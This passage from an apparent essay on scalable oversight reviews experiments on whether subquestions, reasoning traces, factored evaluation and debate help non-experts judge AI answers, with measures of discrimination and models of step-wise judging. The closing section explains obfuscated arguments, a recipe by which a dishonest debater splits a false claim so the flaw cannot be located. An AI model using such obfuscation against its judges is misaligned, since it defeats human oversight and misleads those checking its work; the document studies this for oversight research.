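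This complicates the original proposal for decomposition, which relies on people to choose useful subquestions. If people can't tell a helpful decomposition from an unhelpful one by looking at it, developers who train a model on their preferences will get subquestions that look helpful, whether or not they are. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring what happened when people used each decomposition. They could do this because tests showed whether a repair had worked. It would be much harder where nobody knows the right answer.

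### What repair leaves untested

Every program in the experiment was faulty, and participants had to fix it. An evaluator who distrusted every program would never have been wrong. The results therefore don't show how often people with the aid would reject correct programs or approve faulty ones if the experiment had included both.

Participants could also submit a repair, see how many hidden tests it passed and try again until it passed them all, so nobody had to decide whether a program was correct. But the tests were imperfect. *OJBench* (2025) found that models' scores fell as it added more test cases per problem, because small test sets let wrong programs pass.

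*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people can miss when the available checks don't catch a mistake. In the study, 36 programmers completed small tasks with an AI coding agent, without any decomposition. On some tasks the agent's code was correct, on some it failed the checks, and on some it contained a mistake that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

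Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent mistakes. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the mistake, they rated their confidence in the finished program four or five out of five. They fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes when the checks had just caught an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Participants in the repair experiment knew about a failure the whole time, so their results may be close to a best case.

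The "non-experts" were also competent programmers. When they wrote programs from scratch for ten problems that GPT-4 could solve, they solved all ten, taking 24.8 minutes on average. A test of scalable oversight needs supervisors who are weaker than the model, and these participants weren't clearly weaker. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test beginners or people who can't program, and results for lay evaluators may be quite different.

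Finally, the study dates from 2024, and its models are now old. GPT-4's first attempts solved 18.3% of the problems in one of the two sets and 6.3% in the other. By August 2025, according to *FAIR* (2025), OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 would have placed sixth among the human contestants at that year's international olympiad, although it solved only 5.9% of the hardest problems on another benchmark. The programs that strong models still get wrong are likely to be much harder than the ones these students repaired, and the mistakes may be subtler. The researchers say they did not test decomposition on subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

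### Measures for judging instead of repairing

When people judge answers instead of repairing them, the ability that matters is discrimination, which means accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones. A simple measure of it is the share of correct answers a person accepts minus the share of incorrect answers she accepts. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero.

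Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers and 90 are correct. One evaluator accepts them all without checking, so she is right 90% of the time. A second accepts 81 of the 90 correct answers and 2 of the 10 incorrect ones. Her discrimination score is 90% − 20% = 70 points, but she is right only 89% of the time, so she ranks slightly below the first evaluator on overall accuracy.

The 90% in this example is the deference baseline, and the second evaluator's gain over it is −1 point. She wrongly rejects nine good answers but catches eight bad ones, so she is worth employing if approving a bad answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. In safety work, it usually does far more harm than that.

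A gain over the baseline can also be misleading. A person can beat the baseline by overruling the model only when she already knows the answer, which is little evidence that she can check answers she doesn't know. In the repair experiment, the baseline was zero because every program was wrong, so a single correct repair would have beaten it.

Wen and colleagues measured judgment in one part of their study, but the judges were AI models. With decomposition, GPT-4's "discrimination accuracy" on its own programs rose from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems. These percentages match whole numbers of programs (10 and 42) out of the 98 that had failed their tests, but not out of the full set of 120. They therefore probably show only how often GPT-4 rejected bad programs, and a judge that rejected every program would have scored 100%.

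To show who gains at judging, researchers would have to mix correct and faulty programs, hide the test results, and report how many of each kind experts and non-experts accept with and without decomposition. Comparing those figures would still require a choice of scale, but an evaluator could no longer score well just by being suspicious or trusting.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that also accounts for what people could judge without help. They first record whether a rater judges an answer correctly without seeing the model's justification. They then sort the cases into four groups, by whether the answer was correct and whether the rater judged it correctly unaided. The score is the average share of correct verdicts across the four groups once raters see the justification. A rater who accepts every answer scores 50%, however accurate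 the model is.

In their human study, 19 students judged answers to competition maths problems, about half of which were wrong. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The difference is about four verdicts out of 152, too small to show whether the reasoning helped or hurt. Language models that had to judge immediately, without working through the problem, improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when shown the reasoning. The weaker judges gained far more on every scale, but they were machines, and the aid was ordinary reasoning instead of decomposition.

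Zhu and colleagues then used language models as raters to compare seven AI systems. The most accurate systems tended to get the lowest scores, mainly because raters found it harder to recognise their wrong answers. If people respond the same way, an evaluator who could catch GPT-4's mistakes may catch a smaller share of a better model's mistakes, while the deference baseline rises.

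## Whether guidance and displayed reasoning help people who lack the relevant knowledge

The bookkeeper's position is harder than that of the programmers in the repair experiment, who knew how to program and saw only faulty programs. She lacks the relevant knowledge and doesn't know whether the answer in front of her is wrong. Recchia and colleagues put 106 people in roughly her position and gave about half of them subquestions for checking the answers, but the subquestions did not help.

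### Laypeople with and without subquestions

The participants were freelancers in the United Kingdom hired through Upwork, an online marketplace. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Experts verified the answers, and the researchers made sure that nobody could find them by pasting the questions into a search engine.

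For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and its argument, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The group with guidance also received six subquestions that GPT-4 had written for checking that answer. Everyone gave a new probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so the deference baseline, the accuracy from always accepting its answer, was 75%.

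People with the subquestions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both groups would have done slightly better by always agreeing with GPT-4. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the subquestions runs from about 3 percentage points worse to about 1 point better, which rules out a large overall benefit from these particular subquestions.

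Before participants saw GPT-4's answer, their typical confidence in the correct answer was about 54%, close to guessing. By the end, it was about 76% with subquestions and 79% without. (These percentages are converted from the researchers' averages, which were in log-odds.) In a secondary analysis planned in advance, confidence in the correct answer rose significantly less in the group with subquestions (p = 0.010).

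That difference came from the questions GPT-4 had answered correctly, where people with subquestions moved less towards its answer than people without them. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer equally. So the subquestions seem to have made people a little more doubtful about correct answers but no more doubtful about wrong ones, which is slightly worse for oversight than having no effect.

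The harm was concentrated in the first of two waves of participants. Among its 67 members, accuracy was 72% with subquestions and 74% without, a significant difference (p = 0.027). Among the 39 people in the second wave, it was 75% with subquestions and 74% without. Recchia and colleagues had changed the instructions and pay between waves, so people in the second wave earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer and had explicit permission to research for longer than 20 minutes, though few did. The bonus may have made everyone more careful, or the first result may have been partly due to chance, but the second wave was too small to show which.

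In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though they moved further towards correct answers than towards incorrect ones. Many participants explained that they had become surer of the answer because they found nothing against it. One used decomposition as it is supposed to be used, working through the subquestions to see whether any result disagreed with GPT-4, a sign that its answer might be wrong. Every result seemed to agree, and the participant became more confident in a wrong answer.

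The researchers also recruited ten people who used only web search and never saw GPT-4's answers. They were also right 73% of the time, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and another two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone in it. Seeing the model's answer may pull both strong and weak judges towards the model's own accuracy. This group can't establish that, because it was small and not randomly assigned. But such an effect would be bad for oversight, because the strong judges are the ones who might have caught the model's mistakes.

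### Poor subquestions, or readers who couldn't use them

The subquestions were not very good. For each of the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, an expert in the field read its six subquestions and marked the ones likely to lead a non-expert's research towards the correct answer. Every set contained at least one useful subquestion, but on average only 39% were useful. Of the subquestions GPT-4 had labelled high priority, only 55% were useful.

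Suppose two of the six subquestions are useful and a participant has time to research two, which she picks at random. She has a 60% chance of picking at least one useful one. She then has to find the right material and understand it.

One Lojban question shows how much the subquestions could vary in difficulty for a beginner. It asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single word. GPT-4's first two subquestions asked for the meanings of the two differing words, which a beginner can look up in a dictionary. Its last asked whether any nuances or idioms in Lojban might affect the translation, which a fluent speaker could answer but a beginner would hardly know how to approach.

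The result has two possible explanations. Laypeople may be unable to benefit from subquestions on specialised topics, or they may have needed better subquestions. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with subquestions written by experts to separate these explanations. The sceptic's premise 2 is that the gains from decomposition go mainly to people who could already judge the task. To support it, the sceptic would need to show that the first explanation is correct and that experts would have gained more from the same aid.

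The experiment might seem to offer some evidence about experts, because the researchers asked participants about their experience with medicine, law and constructed languages. None of the three predicted how much confidence people placed in correct answers (p ≥ 0.26). That is a weak test of expertise, for several reasons:

- The researchers recruited freelancers from a general marketplace, so the sample probably contained few people with serious training in any of these fields.
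- They coded each kind of experience as yes or no, which can't distinguish a barrister from someone who once worked in a law office.
- Their model estimated one effect of legal experience across all 48 questions. An advantage on evidence law would be diluted by the questions on surgery and Lojban.

Most importantly, the model included no term for whether the subquestions helped people with legal experience more than others. Even if legal experience had clearly predicted performance, that would only have shown that such people do better overall. The result is about as consistent with a large expertise-dependent benefit as with none.

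### Explanations for people who cannot solve the problem

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared people with different levels of familiarity more directly, although none of the aids they tested was strictly decomposition. They recruited high-school graduates to judge an AI model's answers to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and the researchers assumed they would not look anything up.

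The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Each person judged eight answers, four correct and four incorrect. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth group read an explanation arguing that the answer was right, and a fifth read arguments both for and against it.

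The trace and its summary are the closest to displayed decomposition because they show intermediate steps, but they don't include subquestions for the reader to investigate. The two-sided explanation is more like a very short debate in which one model writes both sides.

With the answer alone, people accepted 60.4% of correct answers and 54.2% of incorrect ones, a discrimination score of about 6 points. The score was 15 points with the summary, 16 with the one-sided explanation, and 21 with either the trace or the two-sided explanation. According to the paper's abstract, only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but the trace did just as well on this measure.

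People who saw either aid accepted more of the correct answers. Those who saw the trace accepted about as many incorrect answers as before (54.0%), while those who saw both sides accepted fewer (46.9%). If approving a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one, the two-sided explanation is the better aid. But the experiment was small. Even if every judgment is treated as independent, the margin of error for the difference between any two of these scores is roughly 19 points, so all of the gains could be due to chance.

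Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to work it out given more time, or could not solve the problem. Palod and colleagues' table gives the accuracy of each group only as a percentage. The numbers of judgments included below are whole numbers, worked back from those percentages, that reproduce them.

| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
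|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% of 35 | 47.4% of 97 | 46.7% of 60 |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% of 11 | 61.7% of 94 | 58.9% of 95 |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% of 24 | 51.8% of 83 | 57.0% of 93 |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% of 13 | 61.0% of 105 | 51.2% of 82 |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% of 13 | 64.0% of 89 | 56.7% of 90 |

People who said they knew the answer (the left-hand column) did best with no explanation, while people who could not solve the problem were more accurate with every kind of explanation than without one. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect if explanations mainly helped people who could already judge the task.

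The kind of explanation that helped most also changed with familiarity. Among people who might have solved the problem, the two-sided explanation helped most and the summary added little. Among those who could not solve it, the trace helped slightly more than the summary or the two-sided explanation.

These results warrant caution. Each group of people who knew the answer made very few judgments, apart from the 35 made without an explanation. Among people who could not solve the problem, the largest gain is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 16. The answer-only group also made noticeably fewer "could not solve" judgments than the others, so it may have contained abler or more confident people, and its score of 60 may not be a fair baseline for the other groups.

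That baseline is also oddly low, since random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The best result among people who could not solve the problem was 59%, which is 9 points better than guessing. The explanations may have helped the least knowledgeable participants, but 59% accuracy is too low to rely on in a supervisor.

By the counts above, people who could not solve the problem accepted incorrect answers more often with the two-sided explanation (28 of 46, or 61%) than with the summary (26 of 51, or 51%). But Palod and colleagues also recommend the two-sided explanation for the least knowledgeable users, saying that it makes these users less likely to accept incorrect answers than a summary does. They base this on "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was lower with the two-sided explanation only because people also accepted more correct answers.

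### Clearer steps for people who know the material

The results are more encouraging when readers have the knowledge that each step requires. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to check worked solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems. All had taken at least one maths course beyond high school.

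One group read each solution as ordinary step-by-step text. The other three used interactive versions, which colour-coded the quantities, summarised the facts of the problem and let readers move through the solution with buttons. These versions presented the solution as text, pseudo-code and a diagram, respectively. People gave the right verdict 73.5% of the time with ordinary text, 80.6% with interactive text, 82.5% with pseudo-code and 85.6% with the diagram.

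Those figures should be read with caution because nine of the ten solutions each person saw contained an error. Someone who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. Participants also had to say which step was wrong, and their answers are stronger evidence. They identified the wrong step 66.1% of the time with ordinary text and 85.2% of the time with the diagram. Each solution had between four and seven steps, so someone who assumed every solution was wrong and guessed the step would have been right at most a quarter of the time.

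(The paper reports exactly the same overall test statistic for verdicts, for locating errors and for time taken, which looks like a copying mistake. Its separate comparisons between formats do differ from one another.)

All four groups saw the solution in steps, so the experiment compared ways of displaying the steps and did not test whether dividing the solution helps. It shows that people can know everything a task requires and still miss errors that a better layout would help them find. But all the participants could do the arithmetic, so we can't tell whether people who couldn't would have gained less.

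Marketing and sales staff understand the business but often lack the statistical knowledge they need to judge an analysis of sales data. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, had ten of them list the flaws in eight AI-written analyses. Participants read a plain-language account of the method and results, with the code hidden. The researchers warned them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who did best. Even so, the participants found no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions.

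In a second survey, 18 new participants saw the analyses laid out as separate steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives to what the AI had done. The separate steps clearly helped with only one flaw. The AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but had tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this when they saw the steps without alternatives, compared with five of ten who had read ordinary paragraphs in the first survey. When the steps came with alternatives, only four of nine noticed it.

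Groups this small could easily differ by that much by chance, and the people who read paragraphs came from an earlier sample, not from a randomly assigned group. The improvement is still plausible, because anyone who can read the request and see what was tested can notice that they don't match.

Most of the things people failed to notice were things the AI's analysis had left out. In one task, the AI had to explain why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates, and its answer ignored holidays. Marketers know that holidays affect sales, yet most of those in the first survey didn't mention them. They had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it to an unfamiliar kind of document.

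The alternatives might have prompted them to do so. On four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, although not the ones the alternatives pointed to. On three others, where the alternatives were technical, they found fewer. People varied in how well they used the alternatives, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference. We can learn little from this about expertise in data science, because Virk and Liu had excluded anyone with professional experience in it.

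### What skilled people do without an aid

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with an AI coding agent, programmers who rated their Python ability higher fixed more of the silent mistakes, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This shows that skilled people are better supervisors, which nobody disputes. It doesn't test Premise 2, which is about who gains from an aid, because none of the programmers had one.

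In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the mistake. In those 35 cases, they recognised the mistake 30 times and fixed it 26 times. So people mostly failed because they ran the wrong check, and only occasionally because they misread the results of the right one.

In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Thinking of that test takes some skill, but a beginner could understand it once someone suggested it. If many mistakes are like this one, good subquestions could help beginners more than experts, because experts are more likely to think of such tests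 themselves.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, saw experts doing this kind of decomposition without being asked. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes using an AI agent to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left. When users didn't intervene, the agent tended to invent the missing information from the same columns it then used to make its predictions. Its models therefore looked very accurate, but this was no evidence that they could predict who would leave.

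Experts more often broke the problem up, explored the data and challenged the agent's work, while novices more often pasted in the task and accepted the agent's output. Afterwards, experts averaged 51% on questions about what they had built, and novices averaged 22%. Two experts but no novices realised that their model was circular. However, three of the eight experts scored zero, and the experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent.

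Since Ma and colleagues did not assign anyone to decompose the task, it is hard to tell whether dividing the problem helped the experts understand it or whether people who understand data simply prefer to work that way. The novices might have benefited a great deal if someone had divided the task for them, or they might not have known what to do with the parts.

### A step needs something to check it against

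However a task is divided, people can check a step only against what they already know or can look up and understand. They can check the meaning of a Lojban word or a sum this way, but they may not be able to check a claim about the exceptions to the rule against hearsay, even with a good website open, because they have to decide whether the facts fit the exceptions. One participant in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues wrongly concluded that a piece of evidence was admissible because it met several exceptions.

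People who examine a step can still misjudge it if they lack the relevant knowledge. In the first survey by Virk and Liu, a real-estate manager objected that the AI should have used more data for testing than for training, though the usual practice is the reverse. The manager criticised a specific step, as a good evaluator should, but judged it against a mistaken belief.

This helps to explain why the same research can help an expert much more. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. A lawyer who researches its answers would find a contradiction in 80% of the wrong ones, and would think she had found one in 5% of the right ones. If she finds nothing, the odds that the answer is right go from 3 to 1 up to 3 × 0.95/0.20, or about 14 to 1, so she can be 93% confident in it.

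The bookkeeper does the same research, but she would recognise a contradiction in only 20% of the wrong answers. If she finds nothing, the odds that the answer is right rise to 3 × 0.95/0.80, or about 3.6 to 1 (78%). Her search gave her very little evidence, because she would probably have found nothing whether the answer was right or wrong. Many of Recchia and colleagues' participants seem to have updated as if they were as likely as the lawyer to recognise a contradiction.

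On this account, a decomposition helps experts more than non-experts when its subquestions lead to material that only trained people can use. When they lead to a dictionary, a sum or a mismatch that anyone can see, non-experts can benefit at least as much as experts. The quality of a subquestion therefore depends partly on who will answer it. One that would help a lawyer may be useless to a bookkeeper, who may not be able to tell that from its wording.

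### Visible steps can persuade as well as inform

Orderly steps also make an answer look more like the work of someone who knows the subject, so people may accept it more often, whether or not it is right. Non-experts often lack the independent view that an expert might have to compare with the reasoning, so this effect could cancel whatever they gain from the steps.

The evidence for this is mixed. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of incorrect answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, but the second increase is well within the margin of error. Reasoning traces barely changed acceptance of incorrect answers, although the abstract says they increase acceptance regardless of correctness. Among people who could not solve the problem, who should be the easiest to persuade, acceptance of incorrect answers was lower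 with a trace (25 of 49) than without one (19 of 31).

People's ratings of the traces provide better support. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they rated its trace as helpful and 35.6% of the time when they rated it as unhelpful, but they were right less often when they rated it as helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). A convincing trace may have made them less careful, or people who already believed an answer may have rated its explanation more generously. Palod and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions.

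Subquestions may be less persuasive than finished reasoning because the reader has to find the answers. Recchia and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since people with subquestions moved no further towards wrong answers than people without them. But both groups had already read GPT-4's argument, which was itself a series of steps. No group saw the answer without the argument, so the experiment can't show how much the argument persuaded people.

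### How well the evidence supports premise 2

Premise 2 claims that non-experts gain little and that competent people gain more. The evidence for the first claim is moderate and comes mainly from one careful experiment, in which laypeople got no benefit from subquestions that experts considered mostly unhelpful. This is good evidence about the subquestions GPT-4 wrote in 2023, but current models may write better ones. The small gains among people who could not solve the exam problems are weak evidence against the claim, and they come from explanations rather than subquestions.

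The evidence for the second claim is weak. Competent students found more errors when the steps were easier to follow, but nobody tested the same interfaces on people who lacked the arithmetic. In the programming experiment, experts and non-experts gained the same number of percentage points, but they were repairing programs, not judging them. Only the exam study compares judgments across levels of familiarity, and its results count against the claim. Recchia and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments on judging answers that both assigned subquestions at random and recorded people's experience in the relevant fields, but their main analysis didn't test whether the effect of the subquestions depended on that experience.

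Premise 2 has weak support as a general claim about decomposition. It is more believable for specialised subjects where readers need training to use what they find, because the lawyer and bookkeeper calculation gives a reason to expect it there. A direct test would randomly assign some lawyers and some laypeople to receive expert-written subquestions.

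## When a person can judge the steps but not the whole

The laypeople who got no benefit from GPT-4's subquestions had to judge whole answers. Under factored evaluation, where each person judges a single step, a bookkeeper who can't judge a legal argument might still judge part of it. This helps only if people like her reject a false step more often than they would reject a false argument read whole, and don't reject so many sound steps that few sound arguments are accepted.

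### How accurate each judge has to be

Suppose an AI system's argument has n steps and a different person judges each one. Under a weakest-link rule, the argument passes only if everyone accepts their step. A good argument has no false steps, and a bad one has exactly one. Let s be the chance that the person given the false step rejects it, and let f be the chance that a person given a sound step rejects it. Assume for now that people make mistakes independently.

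Suppose an argument passes only if the judge accepts every step, and the judge wrongly rejects each sound step with independent probability f. A good argument with n steps then passes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. With 20 steps, only 36% of good arguments pass if f is 5%, compared with 82% if f is 1%.

Suppose judges spot a flawed step with probability s, object to a sound step with probability f, and reject an argument if they object to any step. If f is very small, they reject arguments with one flawed step at a rate close to s. If f is larger, they reject more of these arguments, but often for reasons unrelated to the flaw. With s = 60% and f = 5%, they reject 85% of 20-step arguments with one flawed step, along with 64% of those with none.

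A bad argument passes with probability (1 − s)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting this from the pass rate for good arguments gives the discrimination score of the whole procedure:

(s − f)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

For 20 steps and s = 60%, the score is 21 points if f = 5% and 49 points if f = 1%. A bookkeeper who reads the same arguments whole and accepts 80% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones scores 10 points, so decomposition would help her in both cases. But if people like her caught the false step only 20% of the time, with f = 5%, the score for decomposition would be 6 points, and she would do better to read the whole argument.

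In long arguments, accepting the sound steps can matter more than spotting the false one. If judges spot the false step 60% of the time (s) and wrongly reject each sound step 5% of the time (f), the score is 21 points. Raising s to 100% would lift the score to 36, while cutting f to 1% would lift it to 49.

The calculation assumes that someone looking at the false step could tell that it is false. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which studies how to train AI systems to check reasoning, explicitly makes a similar assumption, that a judge can check each step locally, given the problem and the steps before it. That is more context than a judge gets in strict factored evaluation, but the assumption still fails for the headache diagnosis, where every step was true and the important facts were missing. Only the person who decides whether the steps support the conclusion could reject that argument.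 Whether it is rejected therefore depends on her value of s, and splitting up the rest of the argument hasn't made her job any easier.

### When more judges help

Having several people judge each step and taking the majority verdict catches more false steps only if each judge is more likely than not to reject a false step. With five independent judges, the majority rejects a false step 68% of the time if each judge has a 60% chance of rejecting it, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Non-experts may have no better than a 50% chance of rejecting a false step that sounds right.

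The vote also reduces mistaken rejections. If each judge rejects a sound step 5% of the time, a majority of five rejects it about 0.1% of the time. The table shows both effects for 20-step arguments when s = 40% and f = 5%.

| Rule for rejecting a step | Good arguments that pass | Bad arguments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One judge rejects it | 36% | 23% |
| At least three of five judges reject it | 98% | 67% |
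| At least two of five judges reject it | 63% | 22% |

The majority vote improves discrimination from 13 points to 31, but it lets through nearly three times as many bad arguments, which would usually be a poor trade in safety work. In both columns, requiring only two objections is better than using a single judge. So pooling can help even when each judge misses most false steps, provided judges reject false steps more often than sound ones. But the best rule depends on s and f, which are hard to measure on tasks where nobody knows the right answers.

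These figures also depend on the judges making independent mistakes. Suppose instead that half of all false steps are easy to spot, so each judge rejects them 90% of the time, and the other half look convincing, so each judge rejects them only 30% of the time. A single judge still catches 60% of false steps on average, but a majority of five catches 58%. The rate falls towards 50% as the panel grows, because a larger panel is nearly certain to catch the obvious mistakes and miss the convincing ones.

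*C2-Faith* (2026) found a blind spot like this in an AI judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, which had to detect altered steps in mathematical reasoning. The altered steps it missed were more likely to contain procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute", while those it caught were more likely to contain something concrete to check, such as a fraction or a square root. Asking the same model five times probably wouldn't help much with the procedural steps. The finding may not apply to people, but people with similar backgrounds could also share a blind spot.

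### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought's 2020 experiment comes closest to testing this arrangement on people. An Ought employee read a full film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% confident was true, or at least 90% confident was false. The employee then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, and a second reader chose quotes to rebut it. These rebuttals make the experiment partly a debate, although no judge saw the whole exchange.

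Ought tested each claim at three depths. At depth 0, people saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with short quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the argument also had subclaims, and each judge saw just one step. Some judged a subclaim from its quotes, while others assumed the subclaims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. The depth-2 arguments averaged about four steps. The analysis covers 49 arguments, or "claim trees", and 2,722 judgments, and at least four people judged every step.

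| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination score | 8 points | 28 points | 38 points |

(The counts for the first two depths include two claims that are missing from the third.)

Most of the improvement comes between depth 0 and depth 1, when judges first see evidence. A depth-1 argument has only one step, so nothing has been decomposed yet. Comparing depth 1 with depth 2 does test decomposition, and those results differ by about two claims. Ought says its results don't show whether this difference is significant. Some depth-2 judges could also read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1, so even a clear difference might have been due to the extra text.

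The accuracy figures are also inflated, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each depth. Judges gave each step a probability of being true, and the rule specified which percentile of those probabilities to use and how high it had to be for the step to pass. The best rule for depth 2 used the 1st percentile, roughly the lowest estimate, and rejected the step if that was below 23%. When Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy fell to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, it was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

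The best rule relied on the most sceptical judge, which makes sense because people tended to think that claims were true. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. This resembles the case where s is below one half, in which a majority would overrule the few people who noticed a problem. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step, which helps explain why the results changed so much with the rule.

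Still, people could recognise a weak step in some of the arguments for false claims without reading the review or the rest of the argument. At least one step had a 25th-percentile estimate below 25% in 9 of the 25 arguments for false claims, but in only one of the 24 arguments for true claims.

Under the 25th-percentile rule, the judges accepted the nine false claims discussed earlier, mostly after overlooking missing evidence. Ought found that complicated single steps also contributed to eight of these nine errors. A judge might have to compare a claim's exact wording with several quotes and then decide how much a rebuttal weakened them.

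Three of the nine also involved ambiguous or figurative language. In one, the claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and in the supporting quotes the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Other remarks in the review made this clear, including a mention that one character had graduated from college, but the second reader couldn't easily fit those remarks into a 200-character rebuttal.

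Ought proposed dividing complicated steps further and using larger trees. This could raise s, but it also creates more chances to reject a sound argument. If f stays at 5%, going from 4 steps to 20 cuts the share of good arguments that pass from 81% to 36%, so the smaller steps would also have to be easier to accept when they are sound. The judges were already rejecting half of the true claims under the 25th-percentile rule, though in 8 of those 12 cases, mistakes by the people who built the arguments contributed to the rejection.

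The judges could have understood the review but had no access to it, so the experiment offers weak evidence that decomposition can help people judge a text they haven't seen. It doesn't show whether decomposition can help people who wouldn't understand the text even if they could read it. The bookkeeper's task looks harder because she may lack both the context around a step and the knowledge to judge it.

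### Noticing that a question has several steps

The judges who struggled with complicated steps may not have realised that there was more than one thing to check. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, tested a simpler version of this skill. They gave 40 crowd workers questions that require connecting several facts, and Wikipedia passages containing those facts. For example, to say where the 40th US president was born, someone has to work out who he was and then find his birthplace.

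The workers answered 80.2% of such questions correctly. When told that a question was complex and asked to divide it into simple ones, they did so correctly 78.2% of the time. When given the simple questions with the answers filled in, they combined them correctly 97.3% of the time. But in the last task, they had to say whether a question was simple or complex, and they were right only 67.9% of the time, though they had already practised on many examples of both kinds. Guessing would have been right half the time. They recognised only 65.3% of the complex questions.

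These results suggest that laypeople may need someone else to tell them where to divide a problem, but that they can combine the answers themselves. However, combining the answers took only about nine seconds per question and usually meant reading off a fact or comparing two. Deciding how much several uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion is a very different task, so these results are limited evidence that laypeople could do it.

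Splitting a question can also lower accuracy when people could have answered it whole. The workers got 84.1% of single-fact questions right. If a question needs two such facts, a mistake about either one makes the answer wrong, and mistakes are independent, someone following the steps would be right about 69% of the time (0.841 × 0.841 × 0.973), compared with the 80.2% the workers achieved by answering directly. Su and colleagues didn't test the full sequence, so this is a rough estimate, but it shows how small errors can cancel the benefit of easier steps.

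### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In debate, the judge doesn't have to check every step, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes debaters who disagree about a large change to a program and narrow the dispute to which version of a software library is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. But this works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

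Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the honest debater to locate, which they called an obfuscated argument.

They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A fairly quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater could argue that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but she can't say which without finding a factor. Her opponent can then split each range into smaller ranges, until nearly every claim the judge might check is true.

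Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to succeed, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that a failure to find factors therefore proves little. But there is a more general recipe. To defend a false claim F, pick a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argue for two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can split each claim again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of checking the false one.

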